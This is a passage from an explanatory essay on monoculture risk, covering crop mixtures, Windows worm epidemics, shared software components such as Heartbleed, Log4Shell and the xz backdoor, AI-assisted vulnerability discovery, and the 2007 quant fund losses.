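The extra protection comes from interrupting the spread of the disease. Suppose each diseased spot in a field of susceptible plants produces ten new ones. If only a fifth of the plants are susceptible and the spores land at random, each spot produces an average of two new ones, because the other spores land on resistant plants. The third round of spread then produces 1,000 new spots in the uniform field and eight in the mixed field. Reducing the share of susceptible plants to a fifth has reduced the number of new spots in that round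 to less than a hundredth.

More generally, if a fraction m of the plants are susceptible, mixing multiplies the disease after n rounds by mⁿ. The plant pathologist K. J. Leonard derived equations for this effect in 1969. C. C. Mundt, a co-author of the Yunnan study, writes in Mew and colleagues that experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals have confirmed the relationship. He thinks this dilution of spores is probably the main reason mixtures work, though there are others. For instance, a plant may strengthen its defenses after contact with a strain that can't infect it, and a mixed field may have a different microclimate.

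This compounding needs several rounds of infection inside the mixed field. If most spores blow in from outside, each susceptible plant receives about as many as it would in a uniform field, and total losses are proportional to the share of susceptible plants. That may have happened in Georgia, where deliberately infected Texas plants grew nearby and the distance from them also affected losses. Mundt notes that mixtures tend to do worse in small experimental plots than on commercial farms, partly because spores drift between plots and partly because researchers often start with unnaturally heavy infections. The Georgia trial may therefore understate how much blended seed would have reduced losses across the whole Corn Belt.

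In theory, mixtures also become less effective as plants of the same variety become more clumped, because more of the spores from an infected plant then land on plants of the same variety. This fits the failure of Yunnan's first trial, in which each field held a single variety, although the region as a whole was diverse.

Farmers in East Germany increased the share of the country's barley land planted with mixtures from nothing in 1980 to 92% in 1990, and the severity of powdery mildew fell from 50% to 10%. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know how much of that fall was due to the mixtures, but its size and timing suggest they helped.

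### What the trials show when pooled

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of crops, animals and other hosts. Across 55 studies of crops, disease was about half as severe in mixtures as in monocultures (51% lower when averaged over experiments, 42% lower when averaged over studies). In experiments on other hosts, mostly invertebrates, greater diversity reduced infection by about 20%. Surveys of natural populations found no consistent relationship between diversity and infection.

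The figure for crops does not necessarily show that mixing protects susceptible plants. If half the plants in a mixture are resistant and the comparison is with a field of only the susceptible variety, disease would halve even without any such protection. Results also vary a lot. An earlier meta-analysis of wheat stripe rust, which Gibson and Nguyen cite, found 28% less disease in mixtures on average, but some mixtures had more disease than the monocultures.

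Crops probably benefit more from diversity than other hosts do because their resistance often depends on single genes with large effects, and because researchers can choose varieties that they already know differ in resistance. In wild populations, which nobody assembles this way, infection can also affect diversity. If parasites do most harm to the most common type of host, rare types have an advantage, so heavily infected populations may become more diverse.

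Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalyzed 211 comparisons in animals and bacteria and found that diversity seemed to protect hosts only from parasites that infect a single species. He used the number of host species as a stand-in for how precisely a parasite must match its host's genes, which he acknowledges is crude. Still, the result makes sense, because mixing types doesn't slow a parasite that can infect all of them.

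Mixtures increase yield much less than they reduce disease. Gibson and Nguyen cite estimates that mixtures yield only about 2% to 4% more than monocultures on average, with a larger advantage where disease is common. The varieties also must be compatible in height, ripening time and quality. Alternating rows suited Yunnan because farmers there harvested by hand. For a farmer with machines and little disease, a few percent more yield may not be worth the trouble, which helps explain why monocultures persist even where mixtures work.

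Mixing would probably have protected Gros Michel less than it protected sticky rice. Resistant plants can intercept spores on the wind, but they can't do much about a fungus that arrives inside a sucker or is already in the soil. Mundt mentions evidence that mixtures sometimes help against soilborne diseases, so mixing might have given some extra protection. Without it, the benefit would have been roughly what Sumner and Littrell found in corn, with losses in proportion to the share of Gros Michel in the field.

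## Identical software: Windows worms and the dispute they caused

Between 2001 and 2004 several computer worms spread around the world within hours, and one within minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It enters through a software flaw, so it can infect only computers with that flaw. The largest worms of those years used flaws in Microsoft's software. Almost every personal computer ran Microsoft's Windows, and in 2003 seven security experts argued that this uniformity was itself a danger, for the same reasons as monoculture in farming.

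### How fast a worm grows

At the time, each computer on the internet had one of about 4.3 billion (2³²) numerical addresses. The simplest worms try to infect computers at random addresses. Most attempts fail because the address is unused or the computer there doesn't have the flaw.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe this process with an equation that epidemiologists use for diseases from which nobody recovers. Let N be the number of vulnerable computers, r the number of addresses that each infected computer tries per second, and i the fraction of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected so far. Each attempt hits a vulnerable computer with probability N/2³². At the start, each infected computer therefore infects

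β = r × N / 2³²

others per second. Later on, more and more of the vulnerable computers that the worm finds already have it, so the growth rate becomes

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i).

This gives an S-shaped curve. The number of infections doubles every 0.69/β seconds at first, then levels off as the worm runs out of targets.

Early growth depends only on the product of r and N. A worm with a tenth as many vulnerable computers to infect spreads just as fast at first if each copy tries ten times as many addresses. Halving the number of vulnerable computers halves the growth rate, but given enough time the worm still reaches all the remaining ones. Mixing different systems therefore slows a worm and limits how many computers it can infect, but it protects the vulnerable ones only if somebody intervenes while the worm is still spreading.

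### Code Red, Slammer and Blaster

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server, a program that sends web pages to visitors. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) reports that Microsoft released a fix on June 26, 2001, and that the worm appeared on July 12. It spread slowly at first because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On July 19, a version without this flaw infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes.

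Code Red spread more slowly than the simple model predicts. At the 11 attempts per second that the *Code-Red* study measured, infections should have doubled every 13 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides, gives a rate of about six per second, which would mean doubling every 23 minutes. One likely reason for the slower spread is that many of the vulnerable computers weren't switched on at the same time. When the worm returned in August, the number of active infections rose at about eight each morning and fell as people went home. Web servers normally run all night, so Moore and his co-authors suspect that many victims were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

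Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003, fits the model much better. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected computers, far fewer than Code Red had infected. But unlike Code Red, Slammer did not have to wait for each address to answer, so each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable computers, the model gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. Matching the reported 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable computers, which is plausible because the researchers thought they had missed some.

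Slammer had no destructive code and did most of its damage by flooding networks with traffic. At many infected sites, the traffic cut off every computer, including those without the flaw. Airlines canceled flights, and some Bank of America cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center near Seattle stopped working. These failures were largely a cascade set off by a common-mode failure, the flaw that the infected computers shared. Within an hour many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could.

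In August 2003, Blaster attacked a part of Windows that ran on ordinary desktop computers, so it had far more potential victims. Outside researchers counted at least 100,000 infected computers. Microsoft, which could count the machines that later downloaded its cleaning tool, put the number at eight million or more. Monitors on the open internet can miss infections inside company networks, which probably explains much of the difference.

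### Witty and the unpopular product

Under the model, a fast worm also doesn't need a popular target. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned after Slammer that a similar worm could infect a population of 20,000 computers in under an hour. In February 2004, the technology blog Freedom to Tinker still gave two reasons why common products suffer more infections: attackers prefer them, and a worm's attempts succeed more often when more computers run the product. The next month, the Witty worm showed that running a rare product gave little protection against a fast worm.

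Witty attacked firewalls and related security products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company much smaller than Microsoft. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that it infected at most 12,000 computers, or about one for every 360,000 internet addresses. It reached nearly all the vulnerable computers in 45 minutes. The victims had taken the trouble to install security software, but ISS had released a fix only the day before. Witty also overwrote random parts of their hard disks. Within 12 hours, half the infected computers were inactive, largely because the worm had crashed them.

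The number of victims is uncertain. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, considers 12,000 too low, because some computers crashed before outsiders could notice them and others were behind additional firewalls. Because the number of active infections stopped rising, Shannon and Moore inferred that Witty had reached nearly every vulnerable computer. That inference doesn't cover customers who had already updated or whose computers the worm couldn't reach.

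Sources also disagree about how Witty started. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected computers in the first ten seconds and concluded that the attacker had chosen or taken over a group of computers in advance. Errata Security (2014) rejects this theory. By the model, the head start would have shortened the spread by only half an hour compared with starting from a single computer. At the height of the outbreak, the average infected computer sent 970 packets a second, which gives a doubling time of about four minutes. At that rate, going from 110 infections to 90% of 12,000 would take about 42 minutes, close to what the researchers observed.

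Code Red also did not exploit a dominant product, since Microsoft's web server was less widely used in 2001 than its free rival, Apache. Even a product with few users creates a monoculture with respect to its flaws, because all of its users share them. Market share limits how many computers one flaw can expose, so Witty infected far fewer computers than Code Red, but this did not reduce the harm to the ISS customers who lost their data.

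### The case against Windows

A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in the antitrust case of the 1990s published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) six weeks after Blaster. Its argument begins with the market share of Windows, which accounted for 94% of American sales of consumer operating systems in 2002 and, by another estimate, more than 97% of use.

They inferred that nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so a worm's author could assume that almost any target was vulnerable. Slammer, one of their main examples, weakens this inference. It infected perhaps only 100,000 of the hundreds of millions of computers running Windows, because most didn't have the database program it needed. Blaster is a better example.

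They also thought that Windows had unusually many flaws. They estimated that its code was four to six times the size of its competitors', held that complexity rises with the square of size, and concluded that one should assume 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This figure comes from applying a rule of thumb to a rough estimate, not from counting flaws.

The next premise was "cascade failure", in which each infected computer attacks others, so spare computers with the same flaw don't help. A worm differs from a cascade such as a power failure because it spreads only between computers that share the flaw. It resembles the corn blight in that respect.

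Geer and colleagues didn't expect patches (fixes for flaws in released software) to solve the problem. Microsoft had issued one about every six days that year. Many home users didn't know how to install them, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without testing. Slammer had exploited a flaw six months after a patch for it was released.

They concluded that governments should enforce diversity by ensuring that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They said this limit "would moot monoculture risk". They also wanted Microsoft to publish how its programs exchanged data, so that customers could switch to other software more easily.

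The epidemic model doesn't support so strong a claim for the 50% rule. If the rule had halved the number of Slammer's targets, the number of infections would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, still far too fast for anyone to stop the worm by hand. Sparing half the computers would have been a large benefit, but the effective number of independent systems would have risen only to about two.

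### What critics said about cost and benefit

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied the same year in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (Aucsmith, 2003), which questions both the idea that networks run "essentially the same software" and the meaning of "cascading failures". Computers with the same operating system differ in version and configuration. Slammer's limited reach supports this point, but Blaster shows that the differences sometimes don't matter.

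His other objection was cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), he points out that airlines standardize their aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. They don't buy as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He adds that computers already have diverse defenses, such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Four months later, the Witty worm infected computers through their firewalls, so those defenses can share flaws too.

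Many customers accepted the argument about cost. Andre Gold, the security director at Continental Airlines, told eWeek that the company considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). It would have needed specialist staff for each kind of system. Windows still had 97% of the desktop market in 2006.

Organizations also had few operating systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) agreed that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems might risk only about 10% of its computers at a time, but he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report with six others, later argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) that two systems are little better than one, and that a single system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less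 expert staff. He also argued that adding a different system can make a network less secure, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part. As recently as 2006, he had told eWeek that the danger was even greater than in 2003.

Diversity also protects less against an intelligent attacker than against independent failures, whose small probabilities multiply, because the effort of attacking each system only adds up. In a reply on the security mailing list Bugtraq, Cowan (2003) estimated that two different systems take about twice as much work to defeat as one, and about twice as much to run. By that estimate, diversity gives the defender no advantage in effort, although it can still delay an attacker or keep some machines running after the first attack.

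The most useful reply came from a workshop that Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a Cornell computer scientist, not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report) held for the US Air Force in October 2007. The Air Force was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the people who set up a computer. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the programs, as worms like Slammer do. Trust attacks exploit assumptions by a network's designers about which machines to trust.

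A monoculture makes technology attacks worse, but it helps against configuration attacks because experts can concentrate on one approved setup. On a mixed network, somebody has probably configured at least one machine badly. Birman and Schneider also thought that mixing systems increases the danger from trust attacks, since one compromised machine can let an attacker into the rest of its network.

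The participants advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture because they believed configuration attacks were the most common kind. The report acknowledges that they had no data to confirm this, and warns that attackers would turn to other methods once the easy mistakes were gone. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) therefore recommends a monoculture only in combination with automated diversity.

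### Making identical copies differ

Automated or artificial diversity makes copies of a program differ without changing what the program does. The most common form is address space layout randomization, which shuffles the locations of a program's instructions and data in memory when the program loads. Without randomization, these locations are predictable, and many attacks work only if the attacker knows them. An attack written for one layout will usually crash a program with a different layout instead of taking control of it.

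The epidemic model gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose there are 256 possible layouts, and an attempt succeeds only if it matches the target's. If a computer recovers at once from each failed attempt, the worm's growth rate falls by a factor of 256. Slammer's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 36 minutes, almost the same as Code Red's. Without recovery, a wrong guess disables the computer, and the worm shuts down most of the machines it fails to take over. Birman and Schneider noted that this was a drawback for the Air Force, which needs its systems to stay available in combat.

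Randomization also depends on keeping the layout secret. *N-Variant Systems* notes that the layout can leak, and that researchers had already defeated several forms of randomization remotely. The paper instead proposes running several variants inside one system, chosen so that the defense doesn't rely on secrecy.

Still, artificial diversity avoids the corn breeders' problem of not knowing which shared trait to vary. Programmers don't know where the next flaw will be either, but they know that many attacks depend on a predictable memory layout, so they can vary the layout without finding the flaw. Customers also keep most of the savings from running a single system.

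### What happened to the worms

Geer and colleagues had written that society couldn't reduce its susceptibility without addressing the monoculture. Windows stayed dominant on desktop computers, but large worms became much rarer. Sasser, another big Windows worm, followed Witty in the spring of 2004. Conficker came more than four years after Sasser, and WannaCry more than eight years after Conficker.

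| Worm | Started spreading | Time since the fix | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (second version) | July 2001 | 23 days | 359,000 |
| Slammer | January 2003 | 6 months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 26 days | 100,000 to over 8 million |
| Witty | March 2004 | 1 day | About 12,000 |
| Conficker | November 2008 | 4 weeks | Several million |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | 2 months | Over 200,000 |

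Three changes probably contributed to the decline. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on the built-in firewall, which had been off by default, and this put many vulnerable computers out of a worm's reach. The same update pressed users to accept automatic patches. The third change, randomization, came with Windows Vista, which most consumers could not buy until January 2007.

The timing suggests that firewalls and patches did more than randomization in the early years, because the long gap in large worms began well before many people had Vista. Automatic updates addressed the slow patching that Code Red had exposed. In the week before that worm's expected return on August 1, 2001, the share of infected machines with the patch rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm was spreading again. Microsoft owned some of the worst-infected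 networks.

Uniformity also makes repair easier, since a single patch works on every copy. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities* that identical copies of a program monitor themselves for attacks and alert one another.

But fewer worms doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. In 2004 Shannon and Moore already considered botnets, groups of computers that an attacker secretly controls, a more sinister threat than worms because they were harder to notice. A criminal who wants to rent out hijacked computers has good reason to avoid a worm that makes headlines. Worms probably declined partly because attackers changed methods, but no experiment separates this from the effect of better defenses.

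Conficker shows the limits of those defenses. Microsoft released an emergency patch in October 2008, about four weeks before the worm began spreading, but it still infected several million computers. Conficker could also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords. Microsoft reported in 2012 that weak or stolen passwords accounted for 92% of the Conficker infections it had studied in businesses. Those infections were configuration attacks in Birman and Schneider's sense, and replacing half the Windows computers with other systems would not have strengthened the passwords.

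WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released the patch. According to the security company Kaspersky, nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, which had both a firewall and randomization. Office networks often let computers share files, so the firewall did little once the worm was inside. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts, including some that had no infections but disconnected their systems as a precaution. Even so, it infected a tiny share of the billion or more computers that ran Windows, partly by luck, because a researcher found a way to halt most of the spread on the first day.

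Which computers the two worms infected depended mainly on how people maintained the same software. A patch removes a shared vulnerability only from the computers that install it. Hospitals, for example, may have old equipment that they can't easily update, so their computers can still share a vulnerability long after most others are safe.

In 2006 Geer told eWeek that Vista's randomization gave him a sense of "total vindication". This was partly justified, because Microsoft had adopted a form of diversity. But in 2003 he had called platform diversity "the only answer", and large worms became rarer without it. The seven authors were right about the danger but mostly wrong about what it would take to reduce it. Automatic updates have also created a new way for many computers to fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines.

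## Shared components inside different products: Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Critics of Windows could see the monoculture they were worried about, because it is much easier to tell which operating system a computer runs than which components a program contains. Programmers build most software out of ready-made components, many of them free, and rival products often contain the same ones. A customer who buys from several companies for diversity may therefore get the same flaw in several products.

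### Direct and indirect dependencies

The most common kind of ready-made part is a library, a collection of code that other programs use for a particular job, such as encrypting messages. Suppose three small businesses have websites that all depend on the same encryption library, L. The programmer who wrote a bakery's order form chose L to encrypt customers' addresses. A dentist bought a booking system that runs on a web server whose makers used L. A theater rents a ticket shop with a payment module that uses a networking toolkit, which in turn uses L.

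The bakery depends on L directly, while the dentist and the theater depend on it indirectly. A flaw in L exposes all three websites, even though lists of the businesses' direct suppliers would have no name in common and only the bakery's would include L. Repairs take longer to reach the indirect users. The bakery can install a corrected L as soon as it comes out, but the theater has to wait for the makers of the toolkit, the payment module and the ticket shop to update their products, one after another.

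Indirect dependencies add up quickly. If a program uses ten libraries and each of those uses ten more, the program depends on 110 libraries, assuming none overlap, but its developers chose only ten. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes how IBM and Red Hat, which sell support for open source software, tried to estimate the work needed to fix a hypothetical flaw in one component of Java programs. They estimated that the flaw could affect 285,000 of three million applications, and that fixing them separately could take 5.7 million hours.

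### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts connections for websites, email and much else. On April 7, 2014, its developers announced a flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The flaw was an accidental error in a minor feature that was enabled by default, although most websites had no use for it.

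*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, lists eight of ten web-server products as vulnerable, including the two most popular, Apache and Nginx. The flaw was also in eight of nine mail servers, and in printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash-register system for pizzerias.

Among the million most popular sites, Apache ran 47%, Nginx 19% and Microsoft's web server, which did not have the flaw, 10%. The market for these three products had an effective diversity of 2.2 by the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. If every Apache and Nginx site used OpenSSL, the figure for encryption libraries was 1.3, about the same as for the cytoplasms of American corn in 1970.

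That assumption is too pessimistic. The security firm Codenomicon assumed something similar when it suggested that 66% of encrypted sites were vulnerable, a figure that was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx. Some of those sites probably ran versions of OpenSSL too old to contain the flaw. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites had been vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites had fixed the flaw before the researchers began scanning. Netcraft's broader survey of encrypted sites found the feature switched on at 17.5% of them.

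The flawed version had come out in March 2012, two years before anyone reported the problem. Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, 2014, and Codenomicon found it independently on April 2. Products built on other encryption libraries, such as GnuTLS or CyaSSL, were not affected.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that keeps a record of what a Java program is doing. Most large programs need a library like this, and few programmers think much about it. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, nicknamed Log4Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a machine.

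The fullest account of Log4Shell is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It traces the flaw to July 2013, when Log4j's volunteers reviewed and accepted a feature that an outside contributor had requested and written. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. By then developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, often several layers down, and the flaw potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices.

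Nobody has a list of Log4j's users, so its developers couldn't warn them directly. Many organizations didn't know whether they used it and had to search their systems before they could fix anything. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding, or roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Meanwhile, researchers who had begun examining Log4j closely found more flaws, and its developers had to release three more upgrades by the end of the month.

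The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have spotted the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j did not have the resources for such a review.

### The xz backdoor

Xz is a set of free tools for compressing files, and many other programs use its library. On March 29, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) warned other programmers that the latest releases contained a backdoor, code that secretly gives an outsider access.

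The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz's library, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to work with another component that does. The attacker therefore reached one of the most closely watched programs on the internet through an indirect dependency that OpenSSH's developers had not created.

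Lasse Collin maintained xz alone and unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements in late 2021, while other accounts, perhaps run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan authority to publish new versions. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the two versions with the backdoor came out in late February and on March 9, 2024. A programmer who read the public source code would have seen nothing wrong, because a crucial part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases.

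Freund found the backdoor because logins on his Debian test systems had become about half a second slower and were using too much processing power. He develops databases and, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes, doesn't consider himself a security analyst. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. Linux Compatible, a news site, reported that most of the affected versions of Linux were either very new or continuously updated. If he had missed the backdoor, it would probably have spread within months to the stable versions that most servers run.

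| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | Xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Accident | Accident | Sabotage |
| Reach | 24–55% of popular encrypted sites | Thousands of software packages | Mostly test and fast-updating versions of Linux |
| Time before anyone reported it | 2 years | Over 8 years | About 5 weeks |
| Who found it | Google and Codenomicon, independently | An engineer at Alibaba | A database developer, by chance |
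| Who maintained the code | One full-time developer and a few volunteers | A group of volunteers | One volunteer, joined by the attacker |

Durumeric and colleagues write that OpenSSL received "negligible support" although most websites relied on it for their security. More maintainers might have caught the two accidental flaws, Heartbleed and Log4Shell, sooner. But adding maintainers does not by itself make a project safe, since xz's second maintainer was the attacker.

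Heartbleed and Log4Shell did much less measurable damage than their reach suggests. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attacks from before Heartbleed became public. They found successful attacks on only 12 machines afterward, excluding one set up as bait. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts predicted. Neither result is conclusive, because the Heartbleed traffic came from a few places and periods, and many organizations don't track which flaw an intruder used. Still, an attacker usually has to act against each target separately, which gives some targets time to repair the flaw, while recipients of a faulty automatic update have no such time.

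### CrowdStrike, where the shared part was a defense

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. The company updates it frequently so that it can recognize new threats. An update released on July 19, 2024, contained an error. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that this was long enough to crash more than eight million devices. Television stations went off the air, and hospitals canceled appointments.

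Microsoft put the number of affected devices at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included hospitals, airlines and other organizations that many people depend on. Any measure of diversity that counts machines equally would not have shown this risk.

CrowdStrike checked the update before sending it, but the checking program had a flaw of its own and passed the faulty file, as TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and whats next* explains. The company sent the file to everyone at once, so customers couldn't learn from one another's crashes. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should release such updates in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the machines and waited an hour,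 about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### Poisoned packages in 2025 and 2026

Since xz, attackers have more often stolen a maintainer's credentials than spent years earning trust. A worm called Shai-Hulud has done this repeatedly since September 2025 on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm looks for their publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that a single breached account had led to malware in hundreds of packages.

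Shai-Hulud's victims don't need to have any code in common, unlike those of the Windows worms, which could infect only computers with a particular flaw. They all use npm, a package registry where anyone with the credentials can publish, and their computers run what they download from it. A company could write all its own software differently from its competitors' and still be vulnerable if its programmers used npm.

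LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use AI models from many companies, suffered two attacks in 2026. Programmers download it about 23 million times a week. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers linked data from the first attack, in March, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. In October an attacker published another version that stole passwords and other credentials.

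According to LiteLLM's preliminary account, the attacker used one engineer's credentials to start the October release and another's to approve it. A second approval normally protects against one careless or compromised engineer, but it added no protection here because both sets of credentials apparently came from the same logs.

### How quickly to install updates

Installing updates quickly reduces exposure to flaws like Heartbleed and Log4Shell, but it increases exposure to faulty or malicious updates like CrowdStrike's and the poisoned packages. Both risks have become more pressing.

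InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects need to release repairs sooner because AI agents can help attackers turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack faster. Log4j's unfinished repair was a clue of this kind. The developers worked on it in public view for more than a week, and a Chinese security company posted about the flaw the day before the official upgrade came out. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the unfinished repair, but it couldn't confirm this.

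Poisoned packages tend not to stay available for long. The malicious LiteLLM release of October was up for less than three hours, so anyone who waited a day before updating avoided it. In November, the Python package store withdrew a malicious version of a Microsoft toolkit after 31 minutes, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports.

Even if everyone delayed their updates, bad releases would often be noticed, because security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims. Three of them caught the malicious Microsoft versions. But the xz backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, and Freund found it only because he was running very new software, so people who delay their updates rely partly on those who, like him, install new releases early.

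A sensible compromise is to install repairs for known flaws quickly and wait a while before installing other new versions. Users of stable Linux versions, who follow roughly this policy, avoided the xz backdoor. The rule doesn't settle every case, because CrowdStrike's update was urgent, and an attacker can present a malicious release as an urgent repair. Staged release works better in these cases, since giving the update to a small group even an hour early can reveal a crash. The remaining customers go without the new protection for that hour. This delay usually matters little, but it would have been too long against a worm like Slammer.

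### AI-run searches for flaws

People can read code to look for shared flaws before anything triggers them, and AI models have recently become good at this. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* describes two early finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video component, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

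Anthropic then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws. It rated 6,202 as serious, and reviewers who checked 1,752 of those confirmed over 90%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Under its earlier name, CyaSSL, it was one of the libraries that had escaped Heartbleed. WolfSSL's users were still exposed to serious flaws, but not to the same one at the same time as OpenSSL's users.

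Repairs have not kept up with findings. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public records in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that 5,276 remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, and that only 217 of these, about 4%, were marked as fixed. Many of the findings were recent, and the records may lag behind repairs, so the eventual share should be higher. But the list had gained only 15 fixes since September.

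Much of this work falls on the same small groups that maintained the code before. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an article from the OpenSSL project in Infosecurity Magazine, puts reports and enquiries at up to 70 a month, compared with about nine in 2025. Only around one report in ten leads to a published flaw, but the rest still take an expert's time.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool inside a huge number of products, stopped accepting security reports for July 2026 because they needed a rest, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Curl's founder later assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe real vulnerabilities. That error rate is far higher than Anthropic's overall rate, perhaps because people had already searched curl thoroughly. Overwork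 is also a security risk, since an exhausted maintainer has more reason to welcome help from a stranger, as Collin did with xz.

AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study in which about half of the AI-written repairs failed. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a more careful approach that GitHub and Microsoft tried on six open-source projects. The companies' AI system flagged 9,791 possible flaws. After automatic sorting and checks by human specialists, the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed repair, and by November 15 they had fixed 55 of the problems.

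## Similar portfolios: the quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. Hedge funds are private investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people. The worst losses were at "quant" funds, which pick shares with statistical models. The American stock market rose on the first three days of that week. By the following Monday, most of the price movements behind the losses had reversed.

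The most likely explanation is crowding, in which many actors hold similar positions, so that each one's exit moves prices against the rest. Crowding doesn't require a flaw in any individual portfolio, because a portfolio that is sound when one fund owns it can be dangerous when twenty do. By contrast, a Texas corn plant was vulnerable to race T even in a field of normal corn, and a server with Heartbleed could leak its memory whatever software other servers ran.

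### Long/short funds and leverage

Most of the hardest-hit funds traded "long/short equity". A fund is long the shares it owns. To go short, it borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender, so it profits if the price falls in the meantime.

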